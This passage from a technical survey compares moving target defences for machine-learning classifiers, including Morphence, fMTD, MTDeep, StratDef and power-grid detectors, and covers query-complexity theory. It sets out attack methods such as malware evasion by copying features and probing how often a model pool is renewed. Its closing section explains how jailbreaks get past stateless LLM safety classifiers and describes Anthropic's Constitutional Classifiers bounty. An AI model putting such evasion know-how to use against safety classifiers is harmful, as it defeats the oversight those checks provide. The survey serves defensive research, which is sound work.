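3. If the distance is below a threshold, the most confident plain model answers. Otherwise, the most confident adversarially trained model does.

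The group set the threshold by measuring these distances for a sample of ordinary images. A threshold at the 95th percentile would send about 5% of that sample to the adversarially trained models unnecessarily. A threshold at the 90th percentile would send about 10%, but it would also send more of the perturbed images to those models, as intended. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images labelled correctly. In both versions of Morphence, nine of the ten models were adversarially trained.

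| Attack | One adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence-2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.37 | 82.65 | 83.34 | 79.44 |
| FGSM | 36.62 | 38.78 | 46.82 | 46.82 |
| PGD | 14.47 | 10.28 | 28.19 | 52.04 |
| C&W | 1.34 | 40.91 | 45.08 | 44.67 |
| SPSA | 59.08 | 62.83 | 70.06 | 75.13 |

Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about four points and increased accuracy against PGD by almost 24. It also raised the share of PGD images that went to the adversarially trained models from 44% to 100%. On digits, the system sorted the ordinary, FGSM and PGD images perfectly at both thresholds, and accuracy under PGD rose from 58% to 94%. Accuracy under C&W fell from 97.75% to 96.41% at the 90th percentile and to 92.28% at the 95th.

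FGSM, PGD and C&W again used the parameters of the base model. In the table, PGD did more damage than FGSM to the single network, as expected, but less to Morphence-2.0 at the 90th percentile. PGD's extra steps had probably fitted the examples more closely to the base model, which made them less effective on the models that classified them.

Sorting improves on the original rule, but it also lets the attacker target the detector. None of the four attacks tried to keep an image's features close to those of ordinary images, as an adaptive attacker would. The published code also uses one trained detector for each set of images, whichever pool is in service, so anything an attacker learns about the detector would still hold after the pool changes. An ordinary photograph that the plain models mislabel will usually fall below the threshold, so the plain models will keep answering it until the next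 renewal.

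## How much of an attack carries over to the next model

Replacing a model stops an attacker from reusing an input only if the new model labels that input correctly. If both models make the same mistakes, saved inputs keep working. In Amich and Eshete's replay test, most of the saved digits failed after a renewal, but most of the saved CIFAR-10 images still worked.

Transferability is the share of adversarial examples fooling one model that also fool another. To describe a pool of n models with one number, Amich and Eshete average this share over every ordered pair:

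average transferability = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ N(i→j)/N(i)

N(i) is the number of altered inputs that fool model i, and N(i→j) is the number of those that also fool model j. Suppose an attacker has 100 altered images, of which 40 fool model A, 50 fool model B and 20 fool model C. Thirty fool both A and B, ten fool both A and C, and ten fool both B and C.

| Images that fool | Also fool A | Also fool B | Also fool C |
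|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 images) | – | 75% | 25% |
| B (50 images) | 60% | – | 20% |
| C (20 images) | 50% | 50% | – |

The six rates average 47%, but 75% of the attacker's saved images still work if the operator replaces A with B, and only 25% if A is replaced with C.

A low rate can mean that the new model is different or that it is robust. Half of the 100 images fool B, so about half of A's images would fool B even if the two models had nothing in common. Only the rise from 50% to 75% reflects shared weaknesses. The formula also counts altered images that the model would have mislabelled anyway. The CIFAR-10 base model mislabels about one in six unaltered images.

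An attacker who has many saved inputs and needs only one to pass can try them in turn, which takes about 1/t tries if a fraction t of them transfer. A new search with RayS takes a median of 328 queries, so trying saved inputs takes fewer queries unless t falls to about 0.3%.

### Accuracy pulls the models together

If one model mislabels 1% of ordinary inputs and another mislabels 2%, they can disagree on at most 3%, because they agree whenever both are correct. Two accurate models can therefore disagree often only on unusual inputs, such as perturbed ones, and ordinary training does nothing to make them disagree there. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) cites earlier work in which attacks seemed to transfer even between networks trained on separate parts of the data.

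In the Morphence pools of four described earlier, retraining each copy on differently transformed images reduced transferability for FGSM as well as SPSA:

| Attack | Images | Transferability, same training images | Transferability, transformed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | MNIST | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| SPSA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| FGSM | MNIST | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

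Adding more noise to the weights has a similar effect. On digits, however, it also made the pool less accurate on both ordinary and perturbed images, which explains some of the added difference between the models.

Transferability depends on the attack as well as the models. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, trained a second network from scratch with the same architecture as the first. C&W examples made on the first network fooled the second 7% of the time for digits, 17% for CIFAR-10 and 7% for German road signs. On CIFAR-10, examples transferred more often when C&W was set to use larger perturbations that pushed the image further across the decision boundary. An attacker who expects the model to change can therefore use a more visible perturbation that is more likely to work on the next model.

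### Voting among retrained copies

Song and colleagues were concerned with cars that recognize road signs. A manufacturer usually installs the same network in every car, so an attacker can extract it from one and design stickers that fool them all. Their defence, fMTD, has each car make its own models when its computer is idle, for example while the car is charging:

1. Add random noise to the factory network's parameters.
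2. Retrain the result until its accuracy stops improving.
3. Repeat this to make, say, 20 models.
4. Classify each sign by majority vote, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of attack.

The vote works because models fooled by the same adversarial example tend to give different wrong labels. In a preliminary test with 20 networks trained from scratch, 51% of adversarial examples caused some disagreement. When all 20 agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time. A malware detector has only one wrong label for each input, so all the models that are fooled give the same label.

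With enough noise, fMTD gave the correct label for 98% of the adversarial examples on both CIFAR-10 and road signs. It did less well on digits, where networks trained from scratch reached nearly 100% but took about twice as long to train (up to four times as long on CIFAR-10). In the experiments, the attacker had the factory network and its training data but not the car's own models. The attacks used C&W's smallest perturbations, which transfer least.

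### A game between two networks

MTDeep uses networks with different architectures and picks one at random for each query. Its pool for digits has a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image, a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence, and a plain multilayer network. Sengupta and colleagues measure how differently an attack affects the networks with what they call differential immunity. For each attack, they take the highest and lowest error rates it causes, in per cent, and calculate

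(highest − lowest + 1)/(highest + 1)

The pool's differential immunity is its lowest score against any attack. For digits, the lowest score was 25.74/89.37, or 0.29, where 1 would be ideal. It came from FGSM examples made on the convolutional network, which caused error rates of 88.37%, 63.63% and 64.28%. Most of the examples still worked when the architecture changed. For six ImageNet networks attacked with universal perturbations, the paper reports 0.34, although its published error rates give 0.40.

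The measure can be misleading because it depends only on the best and worst networks. If an attack always fools nine networks and never fools the tenth, the score is a perfect 1, yet a network picked uniformly at random would be wrong 90% of the time.

Sengupta and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg game, rather than equal probabilities, to decide how often to use each network. The operator first commits to a probability for each network. The attacker, who can learn these probabilities by watching the service, then chooses the most damaging attack. To illustrate the calculation, the table gives the error rates for a game with just two of their networks.

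| Network that answers | Attack made on the convolutional network | Attack made on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.37% | 25.35% |
| Recurrent | 64.28% | 90.35% |

If the convolutional network answers with probability x, the two attacks cause average error rates of

88.37x + 64.28(1 − x) and 25.35x + 90.35(1 − x)

The attacker will choose whichever is higher, so the operator does best by making them equal. This happens at x = 0.29, with an error rate of 71.3%. Always using the convolutional network would give 88.4%, always using the recurrent one 90.4%, and using each half the time 76.3%. In the full game, the operator uses the plain network for 6% of queries, which lowers the error rate only to about 70.8%.

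The full game also takes account of honest users. If a share α of users are attackers, the operator maximizes

α × accuracy under attack + (1 − α) × ordinary accuracy

When α is zero, the convolutional network answers every query because it has the highest ordinary accuracy, 99.1%.

Rotating among models can be worse than using a single model if the mixture is poorly chosen. With adversarially trained versions of the three networks, the convolutional one had an error rate of 20% under the most damaging attack. Choosing among the three with equal probability would give 23%, while the best mixture would give 16%, based on the published figures. The paper gives MTDeep's rate as about 24%, which can't be the optimum, since the operator could get 20% by always using the convolutional network. The figures for the strongest attack come from only 20 images, so these differences are uncertain.

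The game also includes only attacks from a known list, each made for a single network. Song and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows all three to six networks might build one example that fools them all. Because MTDeep picks a network again for each query, an image that fools only the convolutional network would still succeed on 29% of attempts in the two-network game.

### Training small models to differ

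In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) argue that noise and retraining can't guarantee that models differ, and that some architectures in mixed pools are poorly suited to demanding tasks. They make differences between models part of the training goal. Their system is for small devices such as cameras, each of which stores one compact network. A controller chooses which device answers each query, using probabilities from the same kind of game as MTDeep's.

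The compact networks learn to reproduce the output probabilities of one large, adversarially trained network, a method called knowledge distillation. All of them train together, minimizing

average distillation loss + c × largest cosine similarity between two networks' gradients

The gradients here show how to alter an image to increase each network's error. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the same alteration works best on both networks, so the second term penalizes the most similar pair. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

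The six networks in the experiment still resembled others of the same family. The two MobileNets in the pool mislabelled 74% and 70% of PGD examples made on a MobileNet, the two SqueezeNets each mislabelled 59%, and the two ShuffleNets mislabelled 47% and 50%. Some of these errors would have occurred without the attack. The smaller ShuffleNet mislabelled 35% of ordinary photographs, so the attack added only 12 percentage points to its error rate, compared with 43 for the larger MobileNet.

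Even with random scheduling, an attacker can learn which substitute models work better for preparing attacks by comparing their average success over many queries. Qian and colleagues argue that random scheduling prevents the attacker from finding the best substitute, because the answers come from different networks. But if the six networks answered equally often, PGD examples made on a MobileNet or ShuffleNet would cause errors about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for examples made on ResNet-18 or VGG-13. That 60% is still well below the 81% that one of the better substitutes achieved against its closest match.

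Some of the protection comes from the distilled networks themselves, not the scheduling. Even before the controller rotated them, they were about 33 percentage points more accurate on adversarial images than ordinarily trained networks. The tests covered only examples prepared on substitute models, not attacks that search by querying the system.

| Design | Source of difference | How it answers | When it changes |
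|---|---|---|---|
| fMTD | Noise and retraining | Majority vote | When the computer is idle |
| MTDeep | Different architectures | One network, with probabilities from a game | Every query |
| EI-MTD | Penalty on similar gradients | One network, with probabilities from a game | Every query |
| Morphence | Noise, transformed images, some adversarial training | Most confident model | After a set number of queries |

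### Malware detectors under two kinds of attack

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such tested four moving target defences: Morphence, MTDeep, DeepMTD (which works like fMTD) and their own StratDef. StratDef combines different families of model, such as neural networks and random forests, and picks one for each query. The detector receives each program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could change a feature only if the malware should still work afterwards.

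In the transfer attack, the attacker sends programs to the defence, records its outputs and trains four substitute models on them: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The attacker then alters a piece of malware to fool one substitute and sends the altered version to the defence only if it fools at least three of the four.

In the query attack, the attacker copies randomly chosen features from harmless programs into the malware until the defence labels it harmless, which requires no substitute model. The table shows the share of altered malware that evaded the defence.

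| Attack | Android (DREBIN) | Android (AndroZoo) | Windows (SLEIPNIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, highest for any defence | 96.3% | 96.1% | 42.3% |
| Query, average over defences | 72% | 90.3% | 69% |
| Query, highest for any defence | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The transfer rates leave out malware that never fooled enough substitute models, so they overstate the chances of an attacker who must get one particular program through. The Windows attacks were harder because the attacker could add features but not remove them. Most defences failed within 100 queries on Android and 150 on Windows, far fewer than many image attacks need, because switching a yes-or-no feature affects the detector more than slightly changing a pixel does.

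An attacker who knew which features were common in harmless programs could add those first. This reduced the queries needed to fewer than 80 for most defences on DREBIN, and by a further 44% on Windows. Reusing exactly the same changes on several programs worked much less well, succeeding on average 20% of the time on DREBIN and less than 5% on the other two.

MTDeep and DeepMTD hardly changed the model in use, and both did poorly throughout. MTDeep's game always settled on a single model, and DeepMTD renews its models only when idle. StratDef resisted the transfer attack best. Less than 1% of altered programs got through on AndroZoo, although the query attack evaded it there too. Reusing a successful program was also less reliable against StratDef. Programs that had evaded it in the transfer attack did so again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on Windows, compared with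 100% for the other defences.

### When an attacker can copy the pool

The transfer attack didn't require the attacker to know that the defence used a pool of models. Between renewals of the pool, an attacker can train a substitute to imitate Morphence just as they would for a single classifier. On AndroZoo, about 100 training samples were enough for success rates above 80% against nearly all of the moving target defences. Rashid and Such also found that attackers who trained substitutes on a defence's predictions sometimes did better than those who had its original training data. Keeping the training data secret is therefore not enough if anyone can collect the predictions.

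An attacker can estimate the renewal budget by sending the same program repeatedly and noting when its label changes. In a test of up to 10,000 queries, the label changed between queries 3,000 and 5,000 and again between 7,000 and 8,000, which suggested that Morphence renewed its pool after about 1,000 queries or fewer. The attacker could then finish collecting answers before the next renewal. This works only with a program that some pools label differently from others, so an attacker may have to try several programs.

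An attacker also may not need the exact pool, which Morphence's random values protect. Someone with the base model and training data could build many pools by the same procedure, look for an example that fools nearly all of them, and send it to the real one. Song and colleagues assume an attacker who has everything needed to do this to fMTD, but they test only examples made on the factory network. The success of the malware attack, which keeps only examples that fool several substitutes, suggests that examples chosen using the attacker's own pools would work much better.

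Newer designs have not been tested this way either. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that trains each model on a different subset of the input's features and has a random group of models answer each query. The paper measures protection on synthetic data by counting the queries needed by multi-line search, an attack that relies on bisection along many directions. An attack designed for random answers, such as PopSkipJump, might need far fewer.

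### Changing the power grid as well

A power grid operator can change the system that the models monitor. Engineers estimate the grid's state from sensor readings and check that the readings are consistent with one another. In a simplified model, a matrix H links the state to the readings. An attacker who knows H can add false data of the form Hc to the readings, where c is the error they want in the estimated state. The altered readings are still consistent, so they pass the standard check. Neural networks can detect many such attacks, but an attacker can add a further perturbation that evades the network and still passes the check.

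Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, adapted Morphence to this problem. They trained ten models, each on attacks of a different size, and took a majority vote. They also changed H by using devices that alter the reactance of transmission lines (their opposition to changes in current). The table shows results for a simulated grid with 14 connection points.

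| Defence | Attacks detected | Time to build models | Increase in running cost of grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, six adversarially trained | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Large line changes, standard check only | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Small line changes and ten models, one adversarially trained | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

After a line change, readings that were normal an hour earlier may no longer be possible, so an accurate new detector should disagree with the old one about those readings. This avoids the conflict that arises in image classification between making a new model accurate and making it different from the old one. A picture of a 3 is still a 3 after the operator replaces the classifier, so both models should agree about it.

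As in Morphence's own tests, the pool faced attacks made on the base model, while four fixed defences faced attacks made on their own parameters and detected none of them. The attacks also relied on the grid's old settings, so the combined defence depends on changing the line settings before an attacker can learn the new ones. The group cites earlier estimates that changing them every few hours is enough.

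### What rotation costs

Making 20 road-sign models took 45 minutes on the small computer that Song and colleagues used. Voting multiplies the work for each answer, but the computer can start with three models and run more only if they don't agree enough. Depending on how much agreement the operator requires, this used an average of 3 to 8 of the 20 models and cut the running time by about 50% to 80%.

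Disagreement also causes false alarms. When fMTD treated any disagreement as an attack, it flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On road signs, a setting with 4% false alarms stopped nearly all attacks, but the driver would have to identify one ordinary sign in every 25. The experiment assumed that the driver always answered correctly. In the malware tests, Morphence had a higher false alarm rate than most of the other defences, which would mean more work for the analysts who check each alarm.

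Every new model also needs testing, which Goodfellow gave as a reason for freezing models. fMTD accepts a new model once its accuracy on a set of validation images is high enough. That check can run automatically, but it may miss a rare and dangerous error, such as misreading one kind of stop sign in the rain. If each car builds its own models, the manufacturer can't inspect them all before use.

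Users may also get different predictions for the same input. When Rashid and Such sent StratDef the same programs repeatedly, its predictions varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on Windows. Renewal can have a larger effect, since two Morphence pools that each mislabel 15% of CIFAR-10 images could disagree on up to 30% of the images. If a user appeals a decision, the operator can reproduce it only if it has kept the old models and a record of which one produced it.

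## What can be proved about dependent queries

A theorem can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has invented yet, while experiments cover only the attacks they test. An operator setting a query budget would most like a lower bound, a number of queries below which no attacker can succeed. The earliest results are mostly upper bounds, numbers of queries that are always enough for the attacker to succeed.

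### Finding the cheapest change

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while spoiling the sales pitch as little as possible. The spammer sees only labels, starts with one flagged message and one that passes, and knows what each change costs. The filter is linear, like the classifier of 3s and 7s. If its features are numbers, the attack has four steps:

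1. Change the flagged message's features one at a time to match the passing message, until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Use bisection on that feature to reach the decision boundary, then step a known distance away from it.
3. From there, use bisection to find how far each other feature has to move to change the label. A shorter distance means a larger weight.
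4. Go back to the original message and change only the feature that lowers the score most for its cost.

Suppose the spammer has to lower the score by 10. One feature lowers it by 5 per unit at a cost of $1 per unit, and another lowers it by 4 per unit at 50 cents. Using only the first costs $2, using only the second costs $1.25, and any mixture costs between the two. The spammer therefore needs to change only one feature, and the number of queries grows only a little faster than the number of features.

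Many filters record only whether each word appears. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. A spammer can still get a message through without knowing this. They start from a legitimate message and reduce its differences from the spam, removing one difference or replacing two with one, as long as the result still passes. If all differences count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number needed to pass.

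They tested this on two kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages.

| Words the spammer could change | Median queries, naive Bayes | Median queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The resulting messages never cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. The medians leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a first word that mattered. At 500 queries a day, 9,000 queries would take 18 days and 261,000 almost a year and a half.

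Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers whose flagged or allowed inputs form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic has a convex allowed region.

Suppose instead that the flagged region is convex and the attacker wants to minimise the total change, measured as the sum of the sizes of the changes to all features. The inputs within a total change of C form a diamond around the one the attacker wants to send, and each corner changes a single feature up or down by C. If the classifier flags every corner, it must flag the rest of the diamond too because the flagged region is convex, so the attacker needs a total change of more than C. If one corner passes,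 C is enough. The attacker can therefore find the minimum total change by bisection on C.

With 784 features, the diamond has 1,568 corners. An attacker who knows that the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000 needs at most seven rounds, or 10,976 queries, to get within 10% of it. Nelson's group also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 784 queries. Later researchers used the group's algorithm, multi-line search, to test a defence with random groups of models.

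The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. With the ℓ2 distance, the inputs within a given cost form a ball, which has no corners to check. A classifier could flag a region shaped like a ball with one slice cut off, and the attacker would have to find the slice. To guarantee a cost within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, any method needs at least

((1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

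queries in the worst case, where D is the number of features. For 784 features and a cost of up to twice the minimum, this is (4/3)^391, or about 7 × 10^48.

HopSkipJump nevertheless reached its ℓ2 target on ResNet-50 with a median of 1,752 queries. The attack only had to find an adversarial example within a set distance on an ordinary network, whereas the theorem is about guaranteeing a near-minimum distance on the hardest convex classifier. An operator therefore can't use 10^48 as a query budget.

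Both papers assume a classifier that never changes and always returns its actual output, and an attacker who can submit any combination of features. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether knowledge that defeats a spam filter today would still be useful tomorrow if the operator retrained the filter often. Nelson and colleagues left a similar question open.

### When the attacker does not know the training set

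Głuch and Urbanke's *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proved lower bounds closer to what an operator needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made in training. After some yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a plan that assigns a perturbation to every input. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the model could.

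The main argument is a count. There are at most 2^q possible sets of answers to q yes-or-no queries, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. If each plan works against at most a share s of the models that training might have produced, all the plans together work against at most 2^q × s. For a 99% chance of success, the attacker therefore needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99/s)

If no plan works against more than one model in a million, this bound guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee 328, RayS's median on ResNet-50, that fraction, s, would have to be about one in 10^99. The guarantee also weakens if each answer carries more information, as a confidence score does.

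The bound can be large when each part of the decision boundary reveals little about the others. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. For such a classifier on points from two parallel lines, one for each class, Głuch and Urbanke proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends on the few examples nearby, so an attacker who explores one stretch learns nothing about the next. If the operator instead separates the same two classes with a straight line, the attacker can recover it by finding two points on it, however large the training set was.

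The theorem concerns an attacker who wants nearly the highest possible error rate over all inputs. It does not protect a nearest-neighbour classifier from someone who needs a single error, because that attacker can ignore all of the boundary except the part near the input they want to disguise.

Another of their theorems links accuracy to the number of queries. Let η be the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could turn into errors. Let p be the largest share of possible models that mislabel any single input within the attacker's reach. Then

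q ≥ log₂(η/(3p))

With η = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the attacker needs at least five queries. Reducing p to one in a million makes the models 10,000 times less likely to share an error, but raises the minimum by only 13 queries, to 18.

For real networks, p may be far too large for the theorem to help. In the road-sign group's tests, 17% of the CIFAR-10 examples made to fool one network also fooled another trained from scratch. If p is 0.17, the formula's guarantee covers at most one query.

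Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add a secret random choice to any accurate classifier while at most doubling its ordinary error rate. If we ignore an unspecified constant, the modified classifier withstands k queries for perturbations up to 1/(k√d) of the distance between the classes, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 queries and 784 pixels, that is 1/2,800 of the distance.

### How questions use up a secret

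Statisticians have a closely related problem when they reuse data. They can estimate an average from a random sample and say how far off it is likely to be, if they chose the question before seeing the sample. In adaptive data analysis, earlier answers influence the choice of later questions, so the usual margins of error no longer hold.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an example from machine learning competitions. The host, such as the company Kaggle, publishes a set of inputs and keeps the labels secret. Participants submit guesses for all the labels, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. The following attack raises a participant's score without even looking at the inputs:

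1. Submit many random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each input, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose there are two possible labels and the leaderboard uses 4,000 inputs, as in Blum and Hardt's experiment. A random list of labels gets 2,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 32. The lists that score above half average about 2,025 right, so each has a 50.63% chance of being right about any particular input.

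From 1,000 random lists, the participant keeps about 500. On a given input, about 253 of those 500 votes are right on average, only three more than half. The number varies by about 11 from input to input, so the wrong label often wins, but the right one wins about 61% of the time. The final list therefore scores about 61%. The same calculation for other numbers of submissions gives:

| Random lists submitted | Leaderboard score of the majority vote | Score on labels not used for the leaderboard |
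|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 50% |

The last column shows that the participant has learned nothing about the task. Only the final list depends on earlier answers, but that is enough to inflate its score. The best of 1,000 random lists would score only about 52.6%.

Blum and Hardt proved that the gain is on the order of √(k/n) for k submissions and n secret labels, even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n. Here, 1/√n is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding scores to the nearest whole percentage point would not stop the attack. HopSkipJump's averaging of random directions works in the same way.

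*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how many such questions one can answer accurately from a sample. The table shows how the required sample size grows with the number of questions m, at a fixed accuracy.

| Questions and answers | Sample size grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| All questions chosen in advance, exact averages | log m |
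| Questions depend on earlier answers, exact averages | m |
| Questions depend on earlier answers, noise added | √m, times a power of log m |
| Questions come in r rounds, each chosen from the results of earlier rounds | r × log m |

Doubling the sample size only about doubles the number of dependent questions it can support when the answers are exact averages, but nearly quadruples it when noise is added. The noise hides how much any single data point contributed to an answer, so the questioner can't tailor later questions to the quirks of the sample. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improves the bounds, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, answering more than about n² dependent questions from n data points takes time that grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data.

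The last row of the table applies to a method that limits the damage from each round. HopSkipJump's batch of queries around one boundary point would count as a single round, because the attacker chooses them all before seeing any answers.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant who starts at 50% can receive at most 50 improved scores, however many lists they submit. With the Ladder, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root.

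*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that this protection fails if participants can open a new account for each submission, because every account starts without a previous best. Even with one account each, the paper estimates that keeping the error to one percentage point could take a million secret labels. In simulations in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), adding noise of 3/√n to the reported scores mostly neutralized the majority attack. For n = 4,000 labels, the noise is 4.7 percentage points, which is enough to obscure the ranking of honest participants too.

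These results guarantee that reported averages stay close to the true values, not that a model labels a particular input correctly, so none of them gives a query budget for a classifier. They do show that a fixed secret can withstand far more queries if whoever sends them has to choose them all in advance.

The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for each question. An analyst with 4,000 data points could divide them into 15 groups of 265, each large enough to estimate one average to within ten percentage points with 99% probability. This is a form of rotation with a guarantee, because no earlier answer reveals anything about the next group. But it uses up data quickly, even when the last answer would still have been good enough.

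### Retiring a copy once it has answered

Streaming algorithms process long sequences of items using little memory. To estimate the number of different visitors to a website, for example, a program can assign each visitor a random number between 0 and 1 and store only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change this number, and the more different visitors there are, the smaller it tends to be. Practical versions combine many such numbers into a summary called a sketch.

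The usual guarantees assume that nobody chooses the items in response to the program's estimates. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, show that without this assumption an attacker can defeat the AMS sketch, a standard method for estimating the sum of the squares of the item counts. If the sketch stores t numbers, an attacker who sees each estimate can make the estimate wrong by more than half, with 99% probability, after a number of updates proportional to t.

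Their remedy, sketch switching, uses many copies of the algorithm:

1. Give each copy its own random numbers, and feed every item to all the copies.
2. Make one copy active, but keep showing the last published estimate while it remains close to the active copy's estimate.
3. When the two are no longer close, publish the active copy's estimate, retire that copy and activate the next.

Each copy therefore publishes only one estimate. The number of copies needed depends on how many times the true answer can change substantially, which Ben-Eliezer's group calls the flip number. For estimates within 20% of the true answer, their bound treats a change of 2.5% as substantial. A visitor count that rises from one to a million can change by that much about 550 times, so about 550 copies are enough even if the site receives billions of visits.

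The proof starts from the fact that nothing the attacker sees before a copy becomes active depends on that copy's random numbers. Once the copy is active, the attacker still sees the old estimate, so they send the same items they would have sent if that estimate had never changed. For this copy, the whole sequence could therefore have been fixed in advance, and the ordinary guarantee applies. Publishing the copy's estimate ends this protection, but the copy is then retired. If each of the 550 copies has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of failing on a sequence fixed in advance, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%.

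This argument requires the copies to be independent. If they all used the same random numbers, they would hold the same sketch, and switching between them would change nothing. If they shared only some, each published estimate could reveal something about the copies not yet used. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes the method as careful exposure of the copies' randomness. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also report a later method that needs only about the square root of that number of copies, ignoring other factors. It keeps all the copies in use and combines their answers with techniques from differential privacy, which Dwork's group also used to protect a sample.

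This method can't be applied directly to a classifier. A visitor count changes slowly, so the program can repeat an old answer most of the time. But the correct label can change with every query, so replacing the model after each new answer would require almost as many models as queries.

The argument could still protect a classifier that returns only labels under a strict condition: for any input that someone can send, at most a share p of the possible models give a wrong label. An attacker who knows the correct labels learns nothing from correct answers, so they could have chosen all their queries up to the first error in advance. The chance of an error within Q queries is then at most Qp. If p were one in 100,000 and the operator deployed an independently drawn model every 1,000 queries, each model would have at most a 1% chance of making an error.

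Classifiers trained on the same data are not independent in this sense. Morphence's pools share a base model and training images, so answers from one pool can reveal weaknesses that the next pool shares. Most of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled its first pool also fooled later pools, so p must be very high for many of those images.

Giving each model its own training images would make the models more independent, but splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among ten models would leave only 5,000 for each. The models would probably be less accurate, and they could still make the same mistakes. If a photograph of a cat looks like a dog, most models will mislabel it regardless of which cat and dog images they trained on.

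Some inputs also have no clearly correct label. As a picture of a 3 is gradually changed into a picture of a 7, separately trained models switch labels at slightly different points. At some point, about half of the possible models label the picture "3" and half label it "7". Neither label is plainly an error, but the attacker learns from either one which half contains the deployed model, and can use the next query to divide that half again.

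## Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that run large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. Several of these companies therefore add a safety classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each exchange. An input classifier reads the request before the language model answers, while an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

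*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) states that most of these classifiers are stateless, meaning that they judge each request without using earlier ones. A stateless classifier therefore treats the thousandth variation of a blocked request as it would treat the first. Until the operator retrains it, it is a fixed classifier with two labels. Each query gives an attacker one bit of information, whether the classifier blocked it, as in the label-only attacks on images.

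An output classifier's result depends partly on chance, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. An attacker may therefore succeed just by resending a request, as with other randomised classifiers.

### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes input and output classifiers that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning jailbreaks that work on the vast majority of requests about a subject. Like a universal perturbation for images, a universal jailbreak saves the attacker from starting again with each input. The researchers were mainly concerned about people without expert training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once would not help them much.

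The developers trained the classifiers in four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model write requests and answers of each kind.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, apply known jailbreaks to them, and have a model generate further attacks.
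4. Train the classifiers on the results, along with many harmless requests to limit false alarms.

To cover a new danger, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

They tested a prototype in a contest run through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the contest, participants could find out which of their answers had counted and try again.

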